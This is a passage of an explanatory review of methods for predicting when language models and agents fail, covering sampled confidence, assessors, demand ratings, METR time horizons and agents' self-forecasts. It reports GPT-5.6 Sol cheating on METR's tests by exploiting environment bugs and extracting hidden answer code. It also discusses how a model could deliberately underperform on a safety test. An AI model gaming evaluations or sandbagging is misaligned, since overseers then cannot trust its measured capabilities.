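Here μ is the average stated confidence and σ is its standard deviation. If five prompts produce confidences of 95%, 90%, 90%, 80% and 45%, the average is 80% and the middle factor is 0.81. If four of the five answers also agree, the final confidence is 52%. The formula gives higher confidence when a model keeps its answer under pressure, but it can also give an accurate model low confidence. GPT-5-mini answered about 96% of the CoQA questions correctly under SteerConf, but its calibration error was 44 points. Wang and Zhang suspect that the model responded too strongly to the prompt instructing it to be least confident.

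No method was best in every case. On the open-ended tests, the best method for ranking answers was SteerConf for both Qwen models, averaged VPD for DeepSeek-V3.2, and averaged top-k confidence for GPT-5-mini. More elaborate methods weren't necessarily better. One that compares the steps in several chains of reasoning had an average AUROC of 0.698, lower than that of a single stated confidence. This method counts chains as inconsistent when they take different steps, but two valid chains can reach the same answer by different steps.

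The fourth test was the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, which gives the model a fixed list of options. A method called T3 has the model write an argument for every option before it assigns probabilities. T3 had the best average AUROC, 0.858, compared with 0.692 for semantic entropy. But T3 can also change the model's answers. DeepSeek-V3.2 was right 66% of the time with T3 and 78% of the time when it simply answered at a low temperature.

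The calibration errors in these comparisons deserve less weight than the AUROCs. Agreement scores, such as an entropy of 0.90, aren't probabilities, so the researchers had to convert them into confidences. They set aside 50 questions per test for adjustments of this kind. A different conversion would change the calibration errors but not the AUROCs.

### Methods that read token probabilities

Ou and colleagues tested 21 methods, including some that need access to the model's internal numbers, on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. The models did trivia, school mathematics and programming tasks, with and without written reasoning. Results depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned first, but two agreement methods that need only text, Deg and EigV, did best overall. EigV estimates how many different meanings the answers contain, so ten answers that split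 cleanly into three groups would score 3.

Hamidieh and colleagues also found that agreement did better than token probabilities for Mistral 7B. Averaged over eight tests, total disagreement had an AUROC of 0.72, the model's own disagreement 0.62, semantic entropy 0.58, sequence probability 0.57 and P(True) 0.49. P(True) was thus at chance, whereas similar scores did fairly well in Xie and colleagues' tests of other models. These results show that simple scores built from the internal numbers work much better for some models than for others, not that the internal numbers are useless.

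The best method also differs between the two large comparisons. In Wang and Zhang's results, Deg and EigV had AUROCs of 0.782 and 0.776, behind VPD, DiNCo and SteerConf. Deg and EigV did best in the survey by Ou and colleagues, but it doesn't list VPD, DiNCo or SteerConf, so its finding isn't evidence that those three are worse.

### The cost of extra samples

If the airline used semantic entropy with five extra samples for each of its 10,000 monthly messages, it would run its model 60,000 times. It would also need up to 20 entailment checks per message, because five answers form ten pairs and each pair needs a check in both directions. A much smaller model can do these checks, so most of the compute would go to generating the answers. A reasoning model would also generate a new chain of reasoning for every sample. If the model can issue refunds, the airline would have to disable that ability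 in the extra runs to avoid refunding a customer more than once.

Cross-model comparison generates no more text for the same number of samples, but a firm that hosts the models itself has to load each one. In the timing test by Hamidieh and colleagues, ten samples per question from one model took 244 seconds on a single graphics processor. Two samples from each of five models took 392 seconds, mostly because of the extra loading. Using five processors at once reduced that to about 78 seconds.

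Comparing one answer from each of five models also worked better than comparing 20 answers from one model. On trivia, the AUROCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.93 with five models and from 0.71 to 0.84 with 20 samples from one. The size of this advantage is uncertain. With ten samples in total, the same cost analysis gives an average gain of 0.12 from comparing models, while the paper's main results for trivia give 0.04.

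In 2025, Xue and colleagues proposed saving money by calling a second model only when the first model's answers partly disagree. The results of Hamidieh and colleagues count against this rule, because it skips answers that the first model gives consistently, including errors it repeats every time. The airline could instead choose the method by topic, comparing models on every message about refunds and using a single stated confidence for questions about baggage sizes.

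### Whether small models stand in for large ones

Researchers often test confidence methods on small open models, which need little compute and let them read the model's internal values. The table shows results for three methods from Wang and Zhang's comparison, listed separately for each model and averaged over the three open-ended tests. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the calibration error in percentage points.

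| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence, once | Semantic entropy | VPD, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52% | 0.73 / 43 | 0.77 / 22 | 0.83 / 8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65% | 0.67 / 30 | 0.78 / 13 | 0.83 / 9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 0.73 / 15 | 0.78 / 13 | 0.84 / 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82% | 0.77 / 6 | 0.72 / 15 | 0.81 / 9 |

Semantic entropy clearly beat a single stated confidence for the two Qwen models, but it was worse on both measures for GPT-5-mini, the most accurate of the four, and needed six times as many calls. The Qwen results would therefore have led a firm using GPT-5-mini to choose the more expensive and less reliable method.

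Wang and Zhang suggest that GPT-5-mini words the same answer in more varied ways, which makes agreement harder to detect. It is also possible that a stronger model makes fewer arbitrary errors, so it repeats a larger share of the errors it still makes. Some evidence fits this explanation. Ou and colleagues found that larger models got lower uncertainty scores, and Hamidieh and colleagues found that both own and total disagreement tended to detect trivia errors less well as the tested model grew. On SimpleQA, own disagreement had an AUROC of only 0.59 for GPT-4o and 0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Comparing answers across models raised these to 0.70 and 0.58. None of these experiments counted repeated errors directly, so the explanation remains uncertain.

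Sampling can also harm calibration when a model is usually right. GPT-5-mini answered 95.6% of the CoQA questions correctly when it stated its confidence once, and its calibration error was 1 point. Averaging over five samples raised the calibration error to 11 points, probably because a few differing samples lowered the confidence in correct answers. The ranking improved slightly, from an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.73. The airline's model is right 96% of the time, so it is closer to this case than to the Qwen results. Five samples might help the airline choose which replies to hold back, but it would have to recalibrate the scores before showing them to employees as percentages.

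A method that is useful on one model can be misleading on another. When Ou and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B, the agreement method Ecc usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. In Wang and Zhang's tests on larger models, it had an average AUROC of 0.77. Model size may not be the only cause, because the two studies also used different prompts and grading. Neither study tested a current flagship model, and the best evidence about one would come from testing the method on that model's own graded answers.

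## Predicting success from the task and from past results

An assessor is a separate program, usually much smaller than the model, trained on the model's past results to predict which inputs will cause failures. It can flag a risky message before the model runs, whereas checking whether repeated answers agree requires running the model several times for every message.

To build an assessor, the airline would run its model on a few thousand old messages and have someone mark each reply right or wrong. It would describe each message by features, such as its topic, length or words, and train the assessor to predict the marks from those features. The assessor would then estimate the model's probability of success on each new message, and the software would pass the message to an employee if that probability was too low.

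An assessor can separate successes from failures fairly well using a single feature. In the earlier example, 350 of the airline's 400 monthly failures were among the 500 messages about bereavement fares. An assessor that checked only for this topic would assign those messages a 30% chance of success and all others 99.5%, and its AUROC would be 0.93. If the failures were spread evenly over topics, the same assessor would have an AUROC of 0.5.

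No assessor can predict random variation. If a model succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, like the erratic model described earlier, it is no more likely to fail on one task than on another. Training data can also be scarce. At a failure rate of 4%, 1,000 graded replies contain only 40 failures, and a new model's replies must be graded separately because it may fail on different messages.

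### Scoring a model together with its assessor

Ranking assessors only by how accurately they predict a model's success would favour models that always fail, since their results are perfectly predictable. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each model and assessor as a pair. The score is the highest coverage, or share of questions accepted, that keeps the error rate on those questions within a limit such as 10%. The pair must decide which questions to accept before the model answers. In the paper's illustration, a model with 50% accuracy scores higher than one with 66% because its assessor is much better at predicting where it fails.

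The researchers tested 41 models, including three versions of GPT-4o, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. They converted the text of each question into numbers in four ways and trained three kinds of classifier, or assessor, on each conversion, which gave 492 pairs of a model and an assessor. These assessors used only the question. The benchmark also allows assessors to use the model's activations as it reads the question, as some probes do, but doesn't allow them to use its answer.

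Most of the assessors performed close to chance, and the best had AUROCs of about 0.7. The best pairs had good coverage at an error limit of 20%, but their coverage fell sharply at 10% and 5% and was close to zero at stricter limits.

With an AUROC of 0.7, we would expect the share of questions the system can accept to fall sharply as the error limit tightens. Suppose a model answers 75% of questions correctly, like the best one in the study, and the assessor's scores for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. The system could accept 82% of the questions with a 20% error limit, 24% with a 10% limit and only 3% with a 5% limit. The ranking of the pairs also changed with the limit, so the airline should compare assessors at the error rate it can tolerate.

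Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested the assessors, without retraining, on unfamiliar data from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Coverage was lower, and the best pairs were different. As with the probes that Stacey and colleagues tested, a buyer could not have found the best assessor for new questions by testing on familiar ones. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and the assessors were simple baselines, so these results don't set a limit on what a better assessor could do.

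### Rating what each task demands

An assessor that learns from the wording of questions may not recognise a familiar difficulty in new wording. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) instead describes each question by the abilities it requires. Its 18 scales start at 0, for no demand, and currently end at "5 or above". A logic puzzle about how several groups overlap might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other people's beliefs.

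Eleven scales cover abilities such as attention and reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it requires. Ten simple additions need no more mathematical skill than one, but a model that gets each addition right 99% of the time will get all ten right only about 90% of the time. A separate rating measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a model can get multiple-choice questions right by chance.

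A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on the scales. The researchers then ran 15 models on them and fitted a curve for each model and ability, showing how success falls as the demand rises. To stop other demands from distorting the curve, they calculated success at each level using only questions whose other ratings were no higher than that level. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%, so a model with an ability of 4 solves about half of the questions at level 4.

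Comparing these numbers can explain a predicted failure. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the second demand exceeds its ability on that scale. For the main predictions, however, the researchers trained a random forest on the 18 demand ratings and the guessing rating instead of combining the 18 curves. The forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, is an ordinary assessor with 19 carefully chosen features.

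They compared it with an assessor based on numerical representations of the question's words and with a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned to predict success. Each cell gives the AUROC, then the calibration error in percentage points, both averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| Test questions | Demand ratings | Word representations | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
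| From tasks used in training | 0.839 / 1.1 | 0.805 / 3.2 | 0.840 / 4.3 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 / 2.2 | 0.740 / 4.7 | 0.788 / 7.5 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 / 3.7 | 0.480 / 11.4 | 0.692 / 12.1 |

On familiar tasks, the assessor trained on demand ratings ranked questions no better than the fine-tuned Llama did, but it was better calibrated. It also took only four seconds to train on a laptop processor for each model assessed, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the fine-tuned Llama. The demand ratings had a clearer advantage on new benchmarks, where the word-based assessor did slightly worse than chance. The word-based assessor's AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.40, so it tended to give higher scores to the questions that GPT-4o got wrong.

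These differences would affect how many messages the airline has to pass to its staff. Suppose it wants to cut its failure rate from 4% to 2% by passing on the riskiest messages. If the scores again follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.84 it would have to pass on about 12% of messages, compared with 17% at 0.81, 30% at 0.75 and 46% at 0.70, the level of the best PredictaBoard assessors.

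The demand ratings may not be the main reason for the higher AUROCs in this study. On familiar tasks, even the word-based assessor reached 0.85 for GPT-4o, while similar assessors in PredictaBoard reached about 0.7 at best. The demand study mixed questions from 20 benchmarks that varied widely in difficulty, so an assessor could score well by identifying the kind of test a question came from. PredictaBoard's familiar questions all came from one benchmark. An airline's messages resemble each other more than questions from 20 benchmarks do, so the lower figures are probably closer to what an airline would see.

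The strongest models were also harder to predict on new material. The demand-based assessor's AUROC fell from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, but from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues attribute the drops partly to a shortage of questions hard enough for such models to get wrong, and partly to gaps in the combinations of demands that the training questions covered.

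The study has since appeared in *Nature*. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a blog post about the method, claims about 88% accuracy in predicting performance on new tasks for models like GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The closest figure in the 2025 preprint is GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, but that applies to familiar tasks, and on new tasks it was 0.85. An AUROC of 0.88 also doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are right, so a buyer should check which measure the claim uses.

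To use demand ratings in service, the airline would need a language model to rate every message before its chatbot answered. That would add cost, though the researchers found that six of the dimensions predicted success about as well as the full set. A more serious problem is that the general scales could underrate the difficulty of the airline's worst topic. The question "How many days do I have to apply for a bereavement fare?" needs little reasoning and would get low ratings on most scales, but a model without the current policy will often get it wrong.

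### Task length as a single feature

Another approach predicts success from task length alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long a human expert needs to complete it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives 50% and 80% time horizons for each model, which are the task lengths at which METR predicts the model will succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

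According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human completion time. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the human completion time, h is the 50% horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On an older version of its test suite, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. For the curve to give 80% success at 27 minutes, (27/289)^β must equal 0.25, so β is about 0.585. The same curve gives the task length for any other success rate.

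| Success rate | Task length for a human | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes | METR |
| 80% | 27 minutes | METR |
| 90% | 7 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 95% | 2 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | 7 seconds | Calculated from the curve |
| 99.9% | 0.13 seconds | Calculated from the curve |

A 50% horizon of almost five hours can make a model seem more reliable than it is. On this curve, the model would fail 29% of the tasks that take a person one hour. A firm that needs 80% success has to use the 27-minute horizon, which is less than a tenth as long.

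The data include too few short tasks to support the 99% figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, combined two existing task collections with 66 new, shorter tasks. Even if a model passed all 66, the rule of three would only put its failure rate on such tasks below about 4.5%, and repeated runs would not make up for the small number of tasks. The 7-second estimate therefore depends on assuming that the logistic shape holds far from the middle of the curve. A few faulty short tasks could also flatten the curve and move the 99% point a long way. The model may be much more reliable on short tasks than the table suggests, or its failure rate may level off above 1% however short the task is.

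### The ceiling of METR's tests

For the newest models, even the 50% horizon is uncertain. To estimate it, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can solve, and the best models now solve some of the hardest ones. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 has a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR's David Rein told him the measurement is "extremely noisy".

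METR later put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, and METR considers measurements in this range unstable.

Cheating made the result for GPT-5.6 Sol even harder to interpret. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) counted exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallowed as cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. The estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, and METR considered none of these estimates a reliable measure of the model's capabilities.

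In METR's updated assessment, released in November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one of these, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Task length is a poor predictor of failures like these, because a short task can still require judgment that a model lacks.

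The airline couldn't use METR's curve to forecast its own failure rate anyway. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and that AI capabilities vary greatly between kinds of task. Lee adds that the test tasks are self-contained and easy to check, while real work often involves other people and changing goals. The airline could still borrow the method by timing its employees on a sample of messages and checking whether the model fails more often on the ones that take employees longer.

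### Whether easy tasks are safe

Predicting success from demand ratings or task length depends on models failing more often as tasks get harder, which they do on average. In the study of demand scales, success fell as most of the demands rose, and Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on less demanding tests and below 15% on more demanding ones. But a firm that automates only its easy messages also needs the failure rate on those messages to be low enough for the model to handle them unsupervised.

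In 2024, Lexin Zhou and colleagues reported in *Nature* that language models solved hard problems but still made mistakes on easy ones of the same kind. They found no level of human-judged difficulty below which the models were completely reliable. The models they tested are now obsolete, but Moros Daval writes in *How Can Large Language Models Be More Reliable?* (2025) that the pattern, which she calls "difficulty discordance", persists. She also notes that models still tend not to decline questions when they are uncertain, so users get little warning.

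METR's results are consistent with a milder version of this pattern in a newer model. Claude Opus 4.5 could solve about half of the tasks that take an expert almost five hours, but it failed about one in five of those that take 27 minutes. A person who can do the longer tasks would probably do better on the shorter ones than the model did. Part of the gap may come from faulty tasks or from differences in difficulty that completion time doesn't capture, so this isn't a direct retest of the *Nature* study.

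Newer models can also be very reliable on narrow, easy tasks, as the earlier results on school mathematics showed. But a firm can't infer this reliability from a model's success on harder mathematics.

People tend to assume that a model that succeeds at hard tasks will also succeed at easy ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite one study in which people were only slightly better than chance at predicting whether GPT-4 would answer correctly. In another, people who had seen a model's earlier answers overestimated how well it would do next, especially with larger models and when mistakes had serious consequences. An airline manager who sees a chatbot handle a complicated itinerary might therefore trust it with a simple baggage question that it gets wrong. A sample of graded replies to easy messages would be a better basis for that decision.

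### Forecasting a new task without an answer key

An assessor needs graded results, which a firm often lacks when it starts a new task. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models’ Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, looked for ways to forecast success without graded results. They studied tabular tasks, in which a model reads one row of a table and estimates the probability that something is true of the person the row describes. The airline might use a model this way to estimate from a booking record how likely a passenger is to cancel. The model gets no examples of past passengers and their outcomes.

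Performance varied widely, even between tasks based on the same dataset, so a model that predicted cancellations well might do badly at predicting which passengers will miss a connection. Ren and colleagues tested whether several measures that can be calculated without correct answers could predict how well a model would do on a new task, and some were strong predictors. The airline could use such a measure to drop unsuitable tasks before it paid anyone to collect outcomes.

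They also found that a model's probabilities were better at distinguishing its correct predictions from its incorrect ones when the model did well on the task as a whole. This limits how much confidence scores can help with a poor model, because the scores would be least informative on the tasks where the airline had the most errors to filter out.

### Predicting the quality of a long reply

A long reply can be partly right, so a single probability of success may be the wrong thing to predict. In *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025) predict a quality score from 0 to 1 and a 95% interval, which should contain the true score 95% of the time. The airline would learn much more from a predicted score of 0.8 with an interval from 0.79 to 0.81 than from the same score with an interval from 0.6 to 1. Unlike the assessors described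 so far, this method needs the finished reply.

The researchers used Llama 3.2 11B, a small open model, to generate three outputs for each prompt in tasks such as summarising, translation, programming and question answering. For each output, they calculated a confidence score from the agreement between the three or from the model's stated confidence. They trained a random forest on graded examples to convert that score into a predicted quality score and an interval. For comparison, they gave a language model up to 16 graded examples and prompted it to predict the quality directly.

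Deg, the agreement method described earlier, gave the best predictions. Its typical error (the root mean square) averaged 0.14 across 27 combinations of dataset and quality measure, compared with about 0.22 for the language model judge. The paper's text gives the judge's average as 0.29, which doesn't match its table. The random forest's error levelled off after about 16 graded examples.

That average makes the method look more useful than it is. For the fluency of summaries, the typical error was only 0.02, but nearly all the summaries had similar scores, so guessing the same score for every summary would also have been close. The typical error was 0.25 for the accuracy of answers about common misconceptions and 0.36 for whether the model's requests to other software were functionally correct. These two measures are closer to what the airline needs to know about a refund.

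The 95% intervals were too narrow. The table shows how often they contained the true score, calculated from the average shortfalls in the paper.

| Basis of the prediction | Intervals that contained the true score |
|---|---|
| Agreement between outputs (Deg) | 79% |
| Language model judge | 43% to 44% |
| Stated confidence | 6% to 16% |

If the airline sent only replies whose whole interval lay above some minimum quality, even the best method would let through more poor replies than the 95% label suggests. Hsu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the random forest. Another kind of predictor gave intervals that contained closer to 95% of the scores, but it did worse on other measures. The airline could widen the intervals until they contained 95% of the scores in a fresh sample of graded replies, but 16 examples would be far too few for that.

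## Agents that forecast their own success

The predictions so far concern a single reply, which the airline can inspect before sending, whereas an agent acts as it goes along. To handle a refund, it might look up the booking, check the fare rules, issue the payment and update the customer's record, and each step depends on what the earlier ones returned. A forecast of the agent's success has to cover every step, including those the model hasn't chosen yet.

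An agent's errors can compound, or the agent can repair them. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time. If any error makes the task fail, it completes 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, of its tasks. If it notices and fixes half of its errors, it completes 78%.

### Why confidence in each step isn't enough

Both of those figures assume that errors at different steps are independent. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to show how misleading this assumption can be. Suppose a job requires two steps to succeed, and one fair coin toss decides both outcomes. A confidence of 50% in each step is perfectly calibrated, and multiplying the two gives the job a 25% chance of success. But if both steps succeed on heads, the job succeeds half the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the job never succeeds.

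For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the chance that both succeed is

P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. If the airline's agent gets each of two steps right 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, it gets both right 85.5% of the time instead of 81%. Such a correlation is likely when both steps use the same booking record, because opening the wrong record spoils both. Lin and colleagues found positive correlations of this kind when two models worked through ALFWorld, a simulated household in which an agent carries out chores by text command. Beyond the first few steps, multiplying the average success rates gave too low a chance of getting that far without an error.

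Multiplying the chances that each step will succeed gives the chance that the whole job will succeed, if each step's chance is estimated assuming that all the earlier steps succeeded. This works only for jobs that a single failed step ruins, and many agents retry a failed request or change their plan. It is simpler to ask the agent for the chance that the whole job will succeed and compare that number with the final outcome.

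### Forecasts before the work starts

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for such forecasts on 1,140 short Python programming tasks. Each prompt included the task, an instruction not to solve it yet, and a warning that failing later would be a very costly mistake. The model had to reply with only a percentage. They turned off hidden reasoning so that the model could not solve the task before giving its forecast. The model attempted the task in a separate run.

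Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would succeed at from those they would fail. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident and also seemed to distinguish the tasks better. The GPT and Llama models showed no such trend, but several of them distinguished the tasks better than most Claude models did.

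Forecasting errors were larger on larger tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which agents repair or extend real software. A typical solution changes 107 lines across four files. For each task, a second copy of the same model read the code and estimated the probability that the first copy would succeed. It could search the files but could not change them or run anything. Other copies reviewed the finished work, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to look for bugs. Each cell in the table gives the average forecast, then the AUROC.

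| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | Ordinary review | Bug-finding review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% / 0.62 | 73% / 0.58 | 61% / 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% / 0.53 | 77% / 0.51 | 62% / 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% / 0.64 | 61% / 0.55 | 47% / 0.64 |

All three models have successors, but at least one successor, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, still has the problem and gave inflated forecasts for geometry conjectures.

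Forecasts made before the work ranked tasks slightly better than ordinary reviews did for all three models, even though the reviewers had more information. The evidence is weak because none of the differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval for ranking performance is 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 for the review. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible solution distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. In a task involving a web browser's dark mode, the early forecast was 45% because the model doubted that it could find the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw a tidy solution and gave it 82%, but the solution failed.

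An AUROC of 0.62 helps only a little in choosing tasks. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a firm that gave GPT-5.2-Codex only the half of the tasks with the highest forecasts would raise the model's success rate from 35% to about 43%. The forecast percentages were less accurate than predicting the model's overall success rate for every task, which would have produced Brier scores of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best forecasts in the table scored 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

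### Deciding which jobs to take

A forecast matters most when an agent can turn work down. Barkan and colleagues studied this situation with a game that offered the model nine programming contracts, one after another. An accepted contract paid $1 if the model's program passed every test and cost it $1 otherwise. The model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined each contract in the same reply. Earlier contracts and their outcomes stayed in the conversation.

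Accepting a contract with a chance of success p earns 2p − 1 dollars on average, so to maximize average profit, a model should accept whenever p is above 50%. The researchers arranged the contracts so that each model could do half of them. Accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, and perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract. The game was built mainly from 271 tasks that every model in the original group had solved and 193 that every one had failed. Leaving out tasks that only some models had solved probably made good contracts easier to tell from bad ones than in an ordinary mix of work.

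The models differed in how they responded to failure. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many contracts and made a profit of about zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth one, and its profits rose, although its AUROC didn't improve. Its ranking of the contracts had some value from the start, but it couldn't benefit from that ranking while it accepted almost everything. For example, a model that accepts 60% of the contracts it can do and 40% of those it can't earns 10 cents per contract. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also learned to earn more, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

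The instructions helped the models learn this by stating that accepting a contract and failing meant they had been overconfident. Even so, every model's average forecast stayed above 50% throughout the game.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the decisions were approximately rational given the inflated forecasts. If a contract wins or loses a dollar, a model that forecasts an 80% chance of success when the real chance is 50% would expect to make 60 cents on average but would only break even. The researchers fitted a confidence threshold for accepting contracts at each level of accumulated profit, and these thresholds reproduced nearly all of each model's decisions. They also showed that the models were cautious. For example, a model that accepts only above 70% weighs a one-dollar loss about 2.3 times as heavily as a one-dollar gain.

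The evidence for rationality is a little weaker than it looks. Each model wrote its percentage just before its decision, so some of the agreement may come from the model keeping its reply consistent. The paper also uses the thresholds to calculate how much each model values money, and counts it as a sign of rationality that more money always has a higher value. But the formula gives this result for any threshold between 0% and 100%, so no model could have failed that check.

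The same forecasts affect whether a model could hide its abilities by deliberately scoring low on a safety test. To hit a target score, it would have to predict which questions it can solve. Suppose it aims for 40% and tries to answer only half the questions because it expects to get 80% of those right. If it gets only 60% of them right, it will score 30%. Barkan and colleagues think current models would miss their targets by enough for testers to notice.

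### Forecasts while the work is under way

If forecasts improved during a job, the airline could stop a failing agent early. To test whether they do, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, an easier benchmark than SWE-bench Pro. The models could make up to 70 tool calls per task and had to state their chance of success after each one. The researchers told them that the accuracy of these estimates mattered, not success at the task.

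All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident on average as they worked through each task, although the researchers had expected familiarity with the task to improve the forecasts. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. The Sonnets' AUROC rose at first because their confidence increased quickly on tasks they went on to solve. It later fell below its starting value as their confidence slowly increased on tasks they would fail too. Most of the OpenAI models became somewhat better over time at telling the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

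Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite drift. They had a separate copy of the model inspect the unfinished work at three points for signs of confusion, among other things. The table gives the average forecasts.

| Model | 25% of the way | 50% | 75% | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 27% |

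The drop in confidence was little help in spotting failures, because confidence fell about as much when the agent was succeeding. Claude's confidence fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). The two studies differ in their tasks, their models and who made the forecast, so they don't show which of these differences determines whether confidence rises or falls.

A single calibration figure for all the forecasts in a run can hide such drift. Lin and colleagues therefore propose comparing the forecast at each checkpoint with the final outcome and reporting the results separately for each step. Checkpoints from one run share an outcome, so error bars should come from resampling whole runs. The forecasts should also be compared with a baseline that uses only the number of steps the agent has taken.

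They tested this with Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, on 300 questions that required searching for several facts. Pooled over all checkpoints, the calibration error of its stated confidence was 12.5 percentage points. But the model was underconfident by 16.6 points at the first step and overconfident by 32 points at the sixth and last. Recalibrating all the forecasts together cut the pooled error to 2.8 points but left most of the late overconfidence. An airline that looked only at the pooled figure would miss this, even though a late forecast may be its last chance to step in.

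The step-counting baseline had a calibration error of 4.6 points and an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.59 for the stated confidence. With so few questions, neither difference was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered more of the same questions correctly, 71.7% against 65.7%, but it was overconfident at every step, and its forecasts had a significantly worse Brier score than step counting. These runs were short, usually three steps for Qwen, so the figures for later steps are based on few cases.

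The baseline must use only information available when the prediction is made. Of the Qwen runs that ended after three steps, 77% succeeded, compared with 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. A monitor given each run's total length in advance would therefore appear to predict failure well, but that length isn't available until the run ends. The airline should check for this mistake when a supplier reports how well its monitor predicts failure.

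When to step in depends on the consequences of an error as well as its probability. Lin and colleagues contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to undo, with sending an email to the wrong person. They recommend estimating how much intervening would improve the outcome compared with letting the agent continue. Suppose an employee's check costs the airline $2, and the agent has a 5% chance of making an error at its next step. If that step is a $200 refund that the airline could not recover, the check is worth making because it saves $10 on average. The check isn't worth making if the step is a database search that the agent can repeat for a few cents.

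### Reviewing the finished work

One safeguard is to have a model review the finished work. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiment, ordinary reviewers tended to confirm that a solution looked reasonable, and they gave at least 70% confidence to 72% of the failed solutions. Reviewers instructed to find problems gave that much confidence to 45% of the failed solutions. One failed solution was a one-line change meant to add a missing identifier to a library's search results. The ordinary reviewer gave it 85% confidence. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further, found that a later part of the program would drop the identifier, and gave the change 25%.

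Telling an agent to look for bugs can improve its confidence estimates in two ways. It can lower confidence more for bad solutions than for good ones, which makes it easier to tell which solutions to trust. It can also lower every estimate equally, which makes an overconfident model better calibrated but doesn't help distinguish good solutions from bad ones.

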